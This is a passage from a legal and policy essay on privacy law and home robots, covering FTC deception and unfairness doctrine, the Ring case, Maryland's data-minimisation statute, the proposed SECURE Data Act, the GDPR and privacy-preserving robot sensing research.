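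The case is harder if the company says nothing about autonomy. Omitting information is deceptive when consumers need it to correct a reasonable expectation, but companies need not disclose everything that consumers would find useful. Hartzog notes that people learn about robots largely from films and tend to overestimate what robots can do, which makes it more reasonable to believe that the robot is autonomous. The use of a remote operator is surely material, because many people would dress or speak differently if they knew a stranger was watching. The company could reply that buyers in 2026 should know that robots often need human help. Publicity about NEO's remote operators has made this reply more plausible than it was in 2015, at least for buyers who follow the news.

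The FTC could also call the practice unfair. Owners cannot avoid an observer they don't know about, and the FTC used this reasoning in a spyware case to treat invisible surveillance as unavoidable. In the same complaint, the FTC cited the surveillance itself as a substantial harm. Secrecy adds nothing for the customer, because even if a human operator lets the robot do more housework, as the company might argue, the operator could do the same work openly.

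Hartzog also asks whether using a hidden operator is like "pretexting", in which someone obtains financial records by pretending to be the account holder. The comparison fits a company that disguises its staff as a robot to hear confidences, but it fits less well if an operator overhears one by accident while doing housework through the robot.

1X would have a good defence to a claim by NEO's owners, because it tells them about its remote operators and asks them to approve each session. A guest who doesn't know why the rings at the robot's ears have changed colour has a better argument, though the FTC would have to decide how much 1X should do to inform people who are not its customers.

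### Closed eyes and honest anthropomorphism

Suppose an owner asks a humanoid robot for some privacy. It closes its eyes, but a camera on the side of its head keeps recording. The company has made no false statement in words.

Section 5 covers misleading images and conduct as well as words. The FTC once accused Campbell's Soup of deception for putting marbles at the bottom of a bowl in an advertisement to make the soup seem to contain more vegetables. Closing the robot's eyes when someone asks for privacy also resembles the flashlight app's useless choice. The maker could point to a sentence about the side camera in its manual, but Hartzog explains that fine print does not generally cure a misleading impression. A better defence would be that the eyelids are decorative and reasonable people know it, but this is doubtful because people in the interviews assumed that a humanoid could not see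 behind itself.

The maker could avoid the problem by having the robot announce that one camera is still on. Hartzog suggests that robots may often be the best way to give such "just in time" disclosures, because they are present when the information matters.

*Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017) proposed five principles for designing home robots. One of them, honest anthropomorphism, addresses this case by requiring that a robot's humanlike features not mislead people about what it senses or does. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (Leong and Selinger, 2019) built on this principle with a taxonomy of dishonest anthropomorphism, which identifies basic types of misleading humanlike design and the harms each can cause. The taxonomy draws on boundary management and on philosophical ideas about perception and prediction. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022) summarises dishonest anthropomorphism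 as machines exploiting people's instinctive reactions to build false trust or to persuade them deceptively.

People manage boundaries by looking at someone's eyes to predict what that person can see, then deciding whether to undress or pick up a private letter. If a robot's closed eyes mislead them, they lower a boundary they would otherwise have kept. *Block that metaphor* (2018), an article on a draft of Leong and Selinger's paper, explains that they wanted engineers to use the taxonomy when designing for privacy. It describes a household robot as a projection of its manufacturer into the home, a reminder that the company is responsible for the deception.

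The philosopher John Danaher, as Berzuk and colleagues explain, classifies robot deception another way. A robot may give false information about the world, pretend to have an ability it lacks, or conceal an ability it has. Danaher considers concealment the most serious and calls it betrayal, because people let their guard down. On this view, a robot that closes its eyes but has a working camera elsewhere is much worse than one with painted eyes and no camera, which would at most make people overcautious.

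Berzuk and colleagues object that fake abilities can also do harm, because a robot that seems to understand or care may win more trust than it deserves. Section 5 is closer to Danaher's view, since it is easier to show that people would have acted differently if they had known about a hidden camera than if they had known a robot's sympathy was fake.

Honest anthropomorphism also needs a limit, because people treat even plain machines as if they were alive. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) use "anthropomorphism" for users perceiving humanlike qualities in a robot and "anthropomimesis" for developers building humanlike features into it. A family that names its disc-shaped vacuum is anthropomorphizing it, and the manufacturer has deceived nobody. Regulators should therefore concentrate on anthropomimesis, which companies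 control.

Calo suggested in 2009 that the more data a robot collects, the more humanlike it should look, so that people remember they are not alone. This would match a robot's appearance to its data collection, but it assumes that a humanlike appearance makes people more guarded. A design as endearing as Boxie's might make them less guarded.

### Manipulation without false statements

A company could disclose every camera and operator and still exploit its customers' affection for a robot. Hartzog imagines a future version of Rocco, his family's Roomba, with a cute face and a personality. After years of jokes and friendly questions, it coughs, looks up at him and says it will die unless he buys a software upgrade.

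The FTC has some precedents for treating this kind of sales pressure as unfair. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, it gave the example of sellers who take a home appliance apart for inspection and refuse to reassemble it until the owner signs a service contract. It also condemned undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. Rocco's plea might count as undue influence if the owner were a lonely person with dementia, and the unwanted purchase would be a financial injury.

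Section 5 offers less help if the company wants information instead of money. Suppose Rocco asks its owner about his day and the company openly uses the answers for advertising. In the 1980 statement, the FTC said emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Hartzog sees signs that this is changing. In 2014 a federal judge wrote that she was not convinced the law excluded non-monetary harm, though she did not have to decide the point. The FTC also accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Even so, Hartzog calls robot manipulation the agency's murkiest area.

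He points out that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau may have stronger powers in some contexts because it can also act against "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of people's lack of understanding or inability to protect their own interests. That standard describes the exploitation of a person's bond with a robot quite well, but it covers only financial products and services.

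Hartzog asks whether a robot that sells things should have to disclose that its cuteness is a tool for extracting information. If Berzuk and colleagues are right, this disclosure may do little, because the customer could believe it and still respond to the robot's charm. Disclosure, which Hartzog prefers, would then be least effective against the kind of manipulation most specific to robots.

The unfairness test could still apply, because it depends on whether consumers can reasonably avoid an injury, and Calo argued in 2009 that they cannot avoid reactions they do not notice. He suggested requiring companies to sell robots with a cover, or to offer a way to use them without a voice and character. These measures would help more than a warning because they remove the influence. But the FTC would first need evidence that a particular robot caused substantial harm and that informed users could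 not resist its influence. The experiments with Boxie, the menial tasks and the orange juice do not provide that evidence.

### The Ring case

The FTC's 2023 case against Amazon's camera company Ring is a good test of Hartzog's optimism. Like many home robots, Ring's cameras record private rooms and send the video to a company, though they do not move or have faces.

Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Home Security Camera Company Ring* reports that the FTC accused Ring of both unfairness and deception. Ring allegedly gave thousands of employees and contractors unrestricted access to videos from customers' bedrooms, bathrooms and nurseries. According to the FTC, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to female customers over several months, and stopped only after a colleague found out. Ring kept such poor records of access that it could not determine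 how many other employees had done the same. Hackers also took control of customers' cameras.

The FTC also alleged that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. Ring's privacy disclosures did mention using recordings to improve its products, so a robot company that trains models on video from inside homes cannot assume that a general phrase in its policy will satisfy the FTC.

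Security Magazine reports that the order required Ring to pay $5.8 million and set up a privacy and security programme. Ring also had to delete customer videos and face data obtained before 2018, and any work products derived from the videos. This could take away what a company gained by training on video it should not have used. The remedy goes further than Tau's deletion promise, which leaves the trained model unchanged.

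The Ring case supports Hartzog's claim that the FTC can apply Section 5 to new devices and to a company's internal procedures, but it is weaker evidence that the agency can do so in time. The FTC announced its complaint in May 2023, more than five years after some of the conduct. It later sent 117,044 refunds totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each, which is little compensation for someone whose bathroom videos a stranger watched. Ring settled, so no court ruled on whether its disclosures were adequate.

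Later cases have not settled how Section 5 applies to a robot's appearance or manner. The Apitor case, for example, concerned location data from an app. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The alleged victims were the customers who bought the service. The case shows that the FTC still polices exaggerated claims about AI. Such enforcement would help a buyer misled about a robot's autonomy more than a guest whom the robot recorded.

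### The FTC's powers and priorities in 2026

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek penalties if the company violates certain rules and statutes, such as the one protecting children's data, or later breaks an order. In 2021 the Supreme Court held in AMG Capital Management v. FTC that one of the agency's main powers to sue in federal court does not let it make companies return money to consumers. The agency can still obtain refunds by other routes or through a settlement, as it did with Ring. But a robot maker deciding whether to hide an operator may reasonably expect its first punishment to be an order to stop.

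The agency also brings few cases. When Hartzog wrote in 2015, it filed about ten to fifteen privacy complaints a year and mostly pursued the worst conduct. He considered this an advantage, because a new industry would have room to grow while consumers learned what to expect from robots. But for someone a robot is already recording, enforcement will probably come late or not at all. Case-by-case enforcement also leaves companies to infer the rules from settlements with businesses that may be quite unlike theirs.

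Hartzog's argument that the FTC avoids sudden policy changes has also weakened. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down the law that let a president remove FTC commissioners only for cause. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the 6–3 decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected the commissioners' independence. The ruling did not change what Section 5 prohibits, but a president can now dismiss commissioners over their enforcement choices, so the agency's priorities are more likely to change after an election. A president who cared about robots could also get the FTC to act on them faster.

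The FTC's recent record does not suggest a general retreat from consumer protection. In November 2026 the landlord Progress Residential agreed to pay $49.75 million to settle charges by the FTC and four states, including allegations that it hid fees and that staff edited dirt out of listing photographs (Novak, 2026, *Private Equity Landlord Settles With FTC for Charging Junk 'Smart Home' Fees*). But the agency has loosened at least one requirement on data from connected devices. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports that it rescinded a policy requiring health apps and smart devices to warn users of breaches of their medical data.

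State attorneys general can bring deception cases under their own laws, which gives consumers some protection if the FTC loses interest. Joglar (2026), in *The FCC just banned most robot vacuums*, reports that the Federal Communications Commission has classified certain foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", including many connected vacuums, as a national security risk. New models may be unable to get the approval they need for sale in the United States, though people can keep using the ones they own. Because the restriction depends on where a robot is made, it could block a foreign vacuum with an accurate recording light but allow an American humanoid that keeps filming after it closes its eyes.

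## Legal limits on data that hold whatever the user agreed to

A robot company can advertise honestly, hide no operator and still collect far more data than its product needs. Section 5 rarely stops this, because the FTC would have to show that the extra collection causes substantial injury. Since 2015, however, states have begun to limit what companies may collect, and several laws require companies to keep data secure whatever their customers agreed to. The argument that robots need new law assumes that US law offers little beyond Section 5 once people have consented, which was largely true when Kaminski and Hartzog wrote that year.

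### Two meanings of "necessary"

Most state consumer privacy statutes contain a data minimisation rule, but they measure necessity in different ways. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, names Texas, Tennessee, Kentucky, Nebraska and Florida among the states that limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for a disclosed purpose. Because the company chooses that purpose, a vacuum maker limited to data reasonably necessary for "mapping your home" could justify collecting almost anything the camera sees if it disclosed "improving our products" as well.

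JD Supra's *Maryland’s New Approach to Data Minimization Creates Unique Compliance Issues* describes this standard as relatively permissive. In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, Fitzgerald (2026) told Congress that Connecticut's attorney general had called his own state's version an "exploitable standard" because businesses could collect data they did not need by mentioning it in a confusing notice.

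Maryland's statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets a company collect only data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the person the data concerns has requested. The company may collect, use or share sensitive data, such as information revealing someone's religion or health, only if it is "strictly necessary" for that product or service. It may not sell sensitive data at all.

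Maryland's law took effect on 1 October 2025, with enforcement from 1 April 2026, according to Langham's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* explains that a company cannot satisfy the rule on sensitive data by rewriting its disclosures, because consent makes no difference. It describes the rule for ordinary data as much less of a change, whereas JD Supra calls Maryland's approach the first of its kind. JD Supra's reading fits the statute better, since the limit on collecting ordinary data doesn't mention disclosure either. Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1365* (2025) would have replaced this limit with the more common wording, but legislators did not enact it.

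California falls somewhere between the two. Under its regulations, the legality of a use also depends on what consumers would reasonably expect, so a broad phrase in a privacy policy is not enough to make the use lawful.

Maryland's rule covers only companies that handled the personal data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers in the previous year, or 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data (Maryland General Assembly, *§14–4702*). A large vacuum maker might be covered, but a start-up with a few hundred humanoids in Baltimore probably would not. The statute also does not define "reasonably necessary" or "strictly necessary", as Hogan Lovells' *Maryland Legislature Passes Comprehensive Data Privacy Bill* notes.

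### Four kinds of robot data

The table shows how the two standards would probably apply to a household robot whose maker is large enough for the statutes to cover.

| Data | Disclosed-purpose standard | Maryland's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Floor map | Allowed if the notice mentions mapping | Allowed as far as the robot or its app needs the map |
| Video clip kept for debugging | Allowed if the notice mentions fixing faults | Allowed if the clip helps repair a fault |
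| Guest's voice | Allowed if the notice mentions sound | Doubtful beyond what the owner's request requires |
| Footage reused to train a general model | Allowed if the notice mentions training | Often allowed for ordinary footage; much harder for sensitive footage |

The middle column hardly changes from row to row because the company can meet the standard each time by adding a line to its notice, though opt-in rules for sensitive data still apply. Applying Maryland's standard requires examining more closely what the robot does.

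The floor map is the easiest data to justify, because a vacuum needs it to clean efficiently and the owner needs to see it in an app to mark rooms as off limits. Keeping the map after the owner has closed the account would be harder to defend, as would labeling expensive furniture on it, which doesn't help the vacuum clean.

Maryland has a specific exception that would cover the debugging clip. Under the provision, which Counsel Stack also reproduces, a company may collect, use and keep data internally to "identify and repair technical errors that impair existing or intended functionality". The company has to show that it qualifies and must limit the data to what is necessary for the repair. Twenty seconds of a vacuum stuck under a sofa would qualify, but a year of recordings of every run, kept in case something goes wrong, probably would not. The words "intended functionality" could, however,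 be read broadly. If a humanoid's maker intends it to fold shirts and it cannot yet do so, the company might describe all its training as repairing an error.

A guest's voice poses a problem because the guest has not requested anything. Read literally, Maryland's main rule would stop the robot from collecting any personal data about visitors, even the sound of someone shouting "stop". Another exception probably prevents that absurd result. It protects a company's ability to provide a service requested by "a consumer", who need not be the person the data is about. The owner's request could therefore justify hearing a guest's command or noticing that somebody is in the way, but it would not obviously justify storing dinner conversation, because data used under the exception must still be limited to what is necessary.

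The company might reply that it doesn't know who the guest is. The statute covers only information that someone can reasonably link to an identifiable person, and an unnamed voice may not qualify. If the robot makes a voiceprint to recognise the guest next time, this defence fails and the stricter rule applies. Maryland law counts a voiceprint as biometric data but excludes an ordinary audio recording. The company could hardly claim that recognising a visitor's voice is strictly necessary for vacuuming, though a robot that hands out medicine might need to identify the person asking.

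Maryland's approach leaves a gap for training. For ordinary data, the necessity rule covers only collection. Under a separate rule for later use, a company needs consent to use data for a purpose that is neither necessary to nor compatible with the purposes it disclosed. The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026), which amended the statute from 1 July 2026, left this rule in place. A company that needs video to steer its robot, and discloses from the start that it also trains on the video, can therefore argue that the training is lawful. It could not switch the camera on solely to gather training material.

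For sensitive footage, the strict necessity requirement also covers use. The video may show the owner's prayer mat or a child walking through the room. Maryland treats data about a child as sensitive if the company has "reason to know" the person's age, which leaves less room for deliberate ignorance than COPPA does. The company could still rely on an exception for internal operations that match a customer's expectations or are compatible with providing the requested service. An owner who has read interviews with 1X's chief executive may well expect the company to train on the footage, but a general model for future robots is less plausibly part of the service the owner requested.

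### When more data makes a better robot

These answers all depend on what the robot needs, and robots can nearly always use more data. Kaminski compares a robot's sensing to a telephone call, which has to travel over the company's lines. On that view, the law might treat the sensing as necessary and still protect what it reveals. She separately asks how the law should treat a robot that records more than it needs to function. The answer was fairly clear for early robot vacuums but is much less clear for a robot that learns.

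Proia and colleagues write that a capable home robot would draw on many kinds of knowledge, including pictures, three-dimensional maps, the locations of objects, residents' movements and its own past experience. Any of these might prevent a mistake, so a company can argue that the robot must record the family's routine to avoid getting in people's way while vacuuming, and that keeping six months of those records is better than keeping one month.

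CMS describes Northstar, a humanoid robot announced by the start-up UMA in July 2026, which learns new tasks by watching a person do them. If an owner shows such a robot how she folds towels, the video is plainly necessary for the service she requested. Using the same video to improve every other robot the company sells is a separate purpose.

The company's best reply is that its customers benefit from each other's data. Suppose a vacuum gets stuck on 5% of its runs, and training on pictures from 100,000 homes reduces this to 1%. Every customer gains, but leaving out any one home would make no noticeable difference. Regulators would therefore always find one customer's pictures unnecessary for that customer's own vacuum, though they might find that the company needs pictures from many customers. Maryland's wording favours judging each customer's data separately, since it refers to a service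 requested by the person the data concerns.

The objection about lost training data is most serious here. Crenshaw warns that overly strict minimisation could hinder innovation, and that a rule of strict necessity takes away people's ability to consent. The second complaint is fair, because an owner who would gladly contribute video of her kitchen may be unable to if it reveals something sensitive. Solove has similar doubts about laws that make such choices for people. But Crenshaw's specific examples of harm concern fraud prevention, identity checks and security, and Maryland's exceptions expressly allow companies to prevent fraud and protect their systems.

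Robot companies have other sources of data. They can film staff in mock apartments or pay testers, and iRobot could have paid its testers more. Maryland's statute does not cover de-identified data, so a company could also train on footage from which it had removed everything that could reasonably identify a person. These methods cost more and may capture fewer of the odd situations that confuse robots in real homes. None of the industry's figures measures how much worse robots trained this way would be.

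A company can also make it harder to judge whether data collection is necessary by redefining its product. Tesla has said that its Optimus programme currently focuses "primarily on learning and data collection", according to Mondaq. If regulators measured necessity against that purpose, every recording would count as necessary. Under Maryland's rule, they would consider the customer's purpose instead, and few people buy a humanoid robot to provide its maker with video.

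### Security duties

Security law has never depended much on consent, because nobody consents to a stranger breaking into a robot's camera. Maryland requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect the data they hold, suited to its volume and nature. This duty covers a guest's data as well as that of the robot's owner.

California's connected-device law, in force since 2020, requires manufacturers to build in reasonable security features suited to what the device does and what information it handles. If people can log in from outside the home network, a manufacturer can generally comply by giving each device its own password or making the owner create one before first use. The law applies to companies of any size, including start-ups too small to be covered by the state's consumer privacy statute. Only government lawyers, such as the attorney general, can enforce it.

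The FTC can act against similar conduct under Section 5. In 2013 it brought a case against TRENDnet after hackers used a flaw in the company's home cameras to post live video from nearly 700 of them online. In 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, that poor security can be an unfair practice. Another appeals court threw out an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD in 2018 because it required "reasonable" security without saying what the company had to do. The FTC can therefore punish obvious security failures, but its orders have to be specific.

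The Verge reported in February 2026 that a man trying to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller had gained access to about 7,000 of the vacuums in 24 countries. He could see live video, hear sound and view floor maps from other people's homes. DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and fixed it with two updates in February.

In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in humanoids and robot dogs made by the Chinese company Unitree. It let someone nearby take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. The flaw affected several models, but the researchers did not establish how many robots were vulnerable. They had contacted Unitree in May and said it stopped replying in July. After they went public, the company announced it had completed most of the fixes.

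The same month, the security firm Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to remote servers every five minutes without telling its operator. Because no intruder was involved, the transfers raise questions of notice and data minimisation as much as security. An owner cannot refuse a transfer she doesn't know about, and the robot does not obviously need to send this data in order to walk.

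California's device law addresses flaws in the robots themselves, such as Unitree's. DJI's flaw was largely in how its servers controlled access, so a vacuum with its own password might have technically complied with that law and still exposed its owner's living room. Maryland's broader duty and Section 5 fit DJI's problem better, provided the company does business where they apply.

Minimisation partly helps with security, because nobody can steal a recording the company has deleted. It would not have protected DJI customers' live video, which an intruder could watch even if the company stored nothing. A security duty also does not stop an authorised employee from opening a recording for a purpose mentioned only deep in the terms. Minimisation and security rules work best together, which was the idea behind the Fair Information Practices.

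### A general federal statute

Kaminski ends *Robots in the Home* by suggesting that household robots might inspire Congress to pass a general data privacy law based on the Fair Information Practices. Otherwise, she warns, people may leave robots "at the front door" after a few prominent privacy violations.

Her proposal would help with several problems that consent handles badly. A limit on collection protects guests without anyone having to ask them, and a limit on use still applies after the owner has forgotten the terms. But many different laws could be described as "based on Fair Information Practices." The state statutes passed since she wrote also include rules on purpose, access and security, and most let the company define its own limit on collection. The wording of that limit matters more than whether the law is general.

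Congress came closest to passing a strong version in 2022 with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have tied data collection to the service a person requested. The bill passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 53 votes to 2, according to Fitzgerald, but went no further. Maryland later based its rule on the bill's language. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer whom Quinlan interviewed, attributes the failure of some earlier bills partly to lawmakers from California and other states who did not want to lose their states' own laws.

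The current bill, the SECURE Data Act, takes the weaker approach. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law* quotes its minimisation clause, which limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for each purpose "as disclosed to the consumer". All four kinds of robot data would pass this test as easily as they do in Texas. The bill requires consent for sensitive data, but Fitzgerald points out that, unlike many state laws, it does not rule out acceptance of general terms as consent or ban manipulative screen design. A buyer who ticked one box for a humanoid's warranty, payment terms and cameras might therefore have consented under the bill.

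The bill would also override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. Many federal privacy statutes, including the wiretap law, set a minimum and let states go further, which is why California's wiretap law can be stricter. The SECURE Data Act would instead set a maximum. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* explains that states could not keep or enforce any law that "relates to" the bill's provisions.

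Courts have read that phrase broadly. It would almost certainly displace Maryland's minimisation rule. It could also displace Illinois's biometric statute, because the bill has its own consent requirement for biometric data. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* adds that people might lose state-law claims over data breaches, and the bill gives them no right to sue in return. Enforcers would have to give a company 45 days to correct a violation before taking action. Fitzgerald concludes that passing the bill would be worse than having no federal law.

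If courts read the SECURE Data Act's pre-emption clause literally, some small robot companies could escape both the federal rules and the state laws they replaced. Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to businesses with at least $25 million in annual revenue that handle data on more than 200,000 consumers a year. The consumer threshold drops to 100,000 for businesses that earn a quarter of their revenue from selling data. 1X would reach $25 million by selling 1,250 humanoids at $20,000 each, but the people in those homes and their guests would number far fewer than 200,000. Visitors to its website might also count.

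Supporters' main argument is cost. Crenshaw cites an estimate that differing state laws could cost the economy $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses, and another that California's latest privacy rules will cost businesses at least $4.8 billion over ten years. The first estimate concerns the cost of having many laws instead of one, and the second covers California's rules on cybersecurity, risk assessments, automated decisions and insurance. Neither measures what it would cost a robot maker to collect less data.

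These costs are a good argument for a single national standard, particularly for a company that sells the same robot in every state, but they don't favor the SECURE Data Act's standard over Maryland's, since either could apply nationally. Much of the disagreement is about how strict the national rule should be. EPIC supported the 2022 and 2024 bills, even though both would have overridden some state laws, because it thought their rules were mostly stronger than the ones they would replace.

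The bill is very unlikely to become law in its present form. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 21 April 2026, and it was still in committee at the end of August. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP expects it to influence later bills anyway, according to Quinlan. The newest federal proposal, the Federal Data Stewardship Act, would not help with robots because it concerns the administration's own handling of Americans' data. *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026) announced it on 3 December 2026.

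### How European law handles the same data

Europe is a useful comparison because the GDPR has general limits of the kind Kaminski wants and does not require consent for everything. But the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, said at the June hearing on the SECURE Data Act that "we're not competing with Europe to regulate," according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

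CMS, whose lawyers advise robot companies, sorts the people a robot records by their relationship to it. A company can usually rely on its contract with the owner to process the owner's data, as long as the robot needs that data to work. For a stranger on the sidewalk or a customer in a shop, CMS considers consent unrealistic and thinks the only workable basis is "legitimate interest". That basis requires the company to have a good reason to process the data, to need the data for that reason, and to show that the person's interests do not outweigh that reason.

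Unlike most American statutes, that test sets a limit that protects bystanders who have no dealings with the company. CMS bases its view of how the test would work on a 2018 German ruling about dashboard cameras. The court held that continuous recording without any particular cause was unlawful, but that brief recording triggered by an incident could be justified. By analogy, a robot may use its cameras to steer but may not keep all the footage. Shulman's case suggested roughly the same limit in California, though the German court applied it to a machine.

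Under the GDPR's household exemption, people who use a robot at home for purely domestic purposes generally have no duties. The exemption does not cover the manufacturer when it processes the recordings on its own servers, so a host's guests keep their rights against the manufacturer. Maryland's statute also exempts household activities, but it lacks a balancing test for the guests.

European law is also hard to apply to robots. Companies cannot simply remove the camera to minimise data, because product safety rules require a robot working near people to avoid hurting them. CMS thinks those rules generally do not give a company a legal basis for constant filming, because they require it to manage a risk but do not require a camera. Safety still counts in the balance of interests, where whether the filming is necessary remains open to dispute.

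Engineers often log everything a robot's sensors record to find faults. CMS calls these logs a comprehensive record of the place where the robot works, and they conflict with the GDPR's limit on how long companies may keep data. But other European rules on AI and product liability give companies reason to keep evidence of what their machines did, and sometimes require it. Maryland's exception for repairing errors is simpler but gives companies more freedom.

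The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, accepted in a 2024 opinion that companies may sometimes rely on legitimate interest for training. They need strong safeguards, and reusing recordings from a robot's daily work also requires either a compatible purpose or a separate legal basis. A European robot maker may therefore be able to train on a guest's image without consent, as an American one often can, but it must justify the decision to a regulator if challenged.

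The board added that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. If someone can extract personal data from it, the GDPR still applies, and the people whose data it contains keep their rights under the law. CMS describes those rights as technically challenging to carry out. A guest in Berlin might have a legal right to have their data removed from a humanoid's model, even if the company's only practical way to remove it is to retrain the model.

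## Privacy rules for the design of robots

A company that cannot easily remove a guest's image from a trained model could instead build a robot that never sends the image, or never takes it. Lawmakers could require this by regulating what robots sense, keep and transmit. These rules would not depend on anyone's consent, but they are practical only if a robot that senses less can still do its job.

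### Five principles for home robots

In *Averting Robot Eyes*, Kaminski and the roboticists Matthew Rueben, William Smart and Cindy Grimm expected home robots to cause three types of privacy problem. Data privacy problems concern what happens to recordings, such as contractors watching video of someone's kitchen. Boundary management problems arise when a robot enters or senses a place where people thought they were alone. Social or relational problems arise because people treat a robot as company and may trust it too much.

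Some of these problems involve no data leak. In *Themes and Research Directions in Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, Rueben, Aroyo and colleagues (2018) imagine a robot that learns a family's habits and then does something rude at a dinner party. The guests realise it must have picked this up from someone in the family. The paper suggests robots could return to their default behaviour around strangers.

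Three of the five principles in *Averting Robot Eyes* come from the Fair Information Practices: data minimisation, purpose specification and use limitation. The fourth is honest anthropomorphism. The fifth, dynamic feedback and participation, calls for a robot to keep people informed as it works and let them change what it does. For example, a guest who can send the robot out of the room has some control even if only the owner can use its app.

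Kaminski and colleagues thought good design could prevent many but not all privacy harms, and they considered how law might encourage it. They also warned that regulating a young technology has drawbacks. For example, legislators might require a particular technique before engineers know which ones work. Engineers have since tested several of these techniques.

### Processing data on the robot

Rueben and colleagues distinguish between robots that process data on board, those that rely on a nearby phone or computer, and those that rely on a company's servers. They consider on-board processing the most private, but warn that it may limit what the robot can do.

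Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in *Designing Robots for Families*. They placed a wheeled Temi robot in eight family homes for four days to remind people about routines such as brushing their teeth. A small computer checked each snapshot for people and objects, and sent it to an AI model in the cloud only if it found something relevant. A picture of an empty kitchen would not be sent. But most reminders concerned children, so the pictures that were sent were likely to show children. Another drawback is that the more capable model never receives pictures that the first check wrongly rejects.

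A robot could instead keep all its pictures and send only information derived from them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues report that many systems no longer store raw colour images. Some keep a map that marks only a few key places, such as "bed area" or "bathroom entrance".

Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, tested how much such derived data reveals. They used 120 simulated household scenes, training attack software on some and testing it on others. For navigation, they compared a map with real distances, a map with rescaled coordinates, and a diagram of which places connect. The robot reached its destination every time with all three, by equally efficient routes. The attack software tried to match a slightly altered copy of each map to the right scene. It succeeded 97% of the time with the real-distance map and 53% with the rescaled map.

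The connection diagram was easier to match than the rescaled map, although it contained less explicit detail. In a second set of 120 simulated houses, the rescaled map was easier to match. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that a more abstract map is always more private.

In another task, Xu and Ayday replaced the name of the object the robot was looking for with a region of the room. The attacker's score for guessing the object fell from a perfect 1 to 0.08, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. In a separate task, simplifying the shapes of obstacles lowered the attacker's score for identifying them from 0.70 to 0.56, but it also lowered the robot's score for detecting collisions from 1 to 0.95, a drop that matters more if the obstacle could be a toddler.

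These results suggest that a rule requiring pictures to stay on the robot would leave a good deal of information about the home unprotected. They do not prove that a company could recognise a real home months later, because they came from simulations and the matching test used altered copies of the same map instead of a new map from a later visit.

### Seeing less detail

A robot can avoid a table without being able to read a letter lying on it. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026) tested software for labelling every part of a room as a chair, a door and so on. It used colour images of only 16 by 12 pixels and detailed depth images, which record the distance to each visible point. They scored the software by how much its labels overlapped with the correct ones, averaged across types of object.

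| What the software received | Score on rooms from the collection used in training | Score on an unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Full colour and depth | 71.2% | 50.6% |
| Tiny colour pictures and depth | 72.2% | 41.2% |
| Depth only | 68.4% | 37.7% |
| Tiny colour pictures only | 40.6% | 17.7% |

On familiar kinds of rooms, the combination scored no lower than a strong system using full colour, but on the unfamiliar collection it scored about nine points lower. The second result is more relevant to household robots, which mostly work in homes their developers have never seen.

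Depth images and tiny pictures protected privacy much better than full-colour pictures. Text-recognition software correctly read 331 of 384 pieces of text in full-colour pictures of bank cards, passports and private chats, but none in the depth images or tiny pictures. An AI model also failed to identify people's hair colour, eye colour or glasses from either. But Huang and colleagues did not test what a detailed depth image reveals about a body, and the outline of someone getting out of the bath may be private even without those details.

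In a test on a real robot in one indoor space, the system correctly located five of six doors and pieces of furniture, but it also proposed two places to find a table where there was none. Its training pictures were ordinary photographs that had been shrunk, and tests with a purpose-built low-resolution camera are still planned. Such a camera would be more private because it would never take a clear picture in the first place.

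How private a tiny picture is depends on the test used. *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used an AI model to assess 130 pictures of faces, cards, passports and chats. At 16 by 16 pixels, the model still classified about half as containing private information, often because it recognised the shape of a card, but it rated that information unreadable in every case.

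*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports two user studies in which people preferred cameras that capture less detail to begin with. The resolution they wanted depended on how close the robot was, so the paper proposes a setting that adjusts resolution with distance. An owner checking on the dog from work would still need a clearer picture, but the robot could provide one on request without using it to steer.

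### Blurring people and objects

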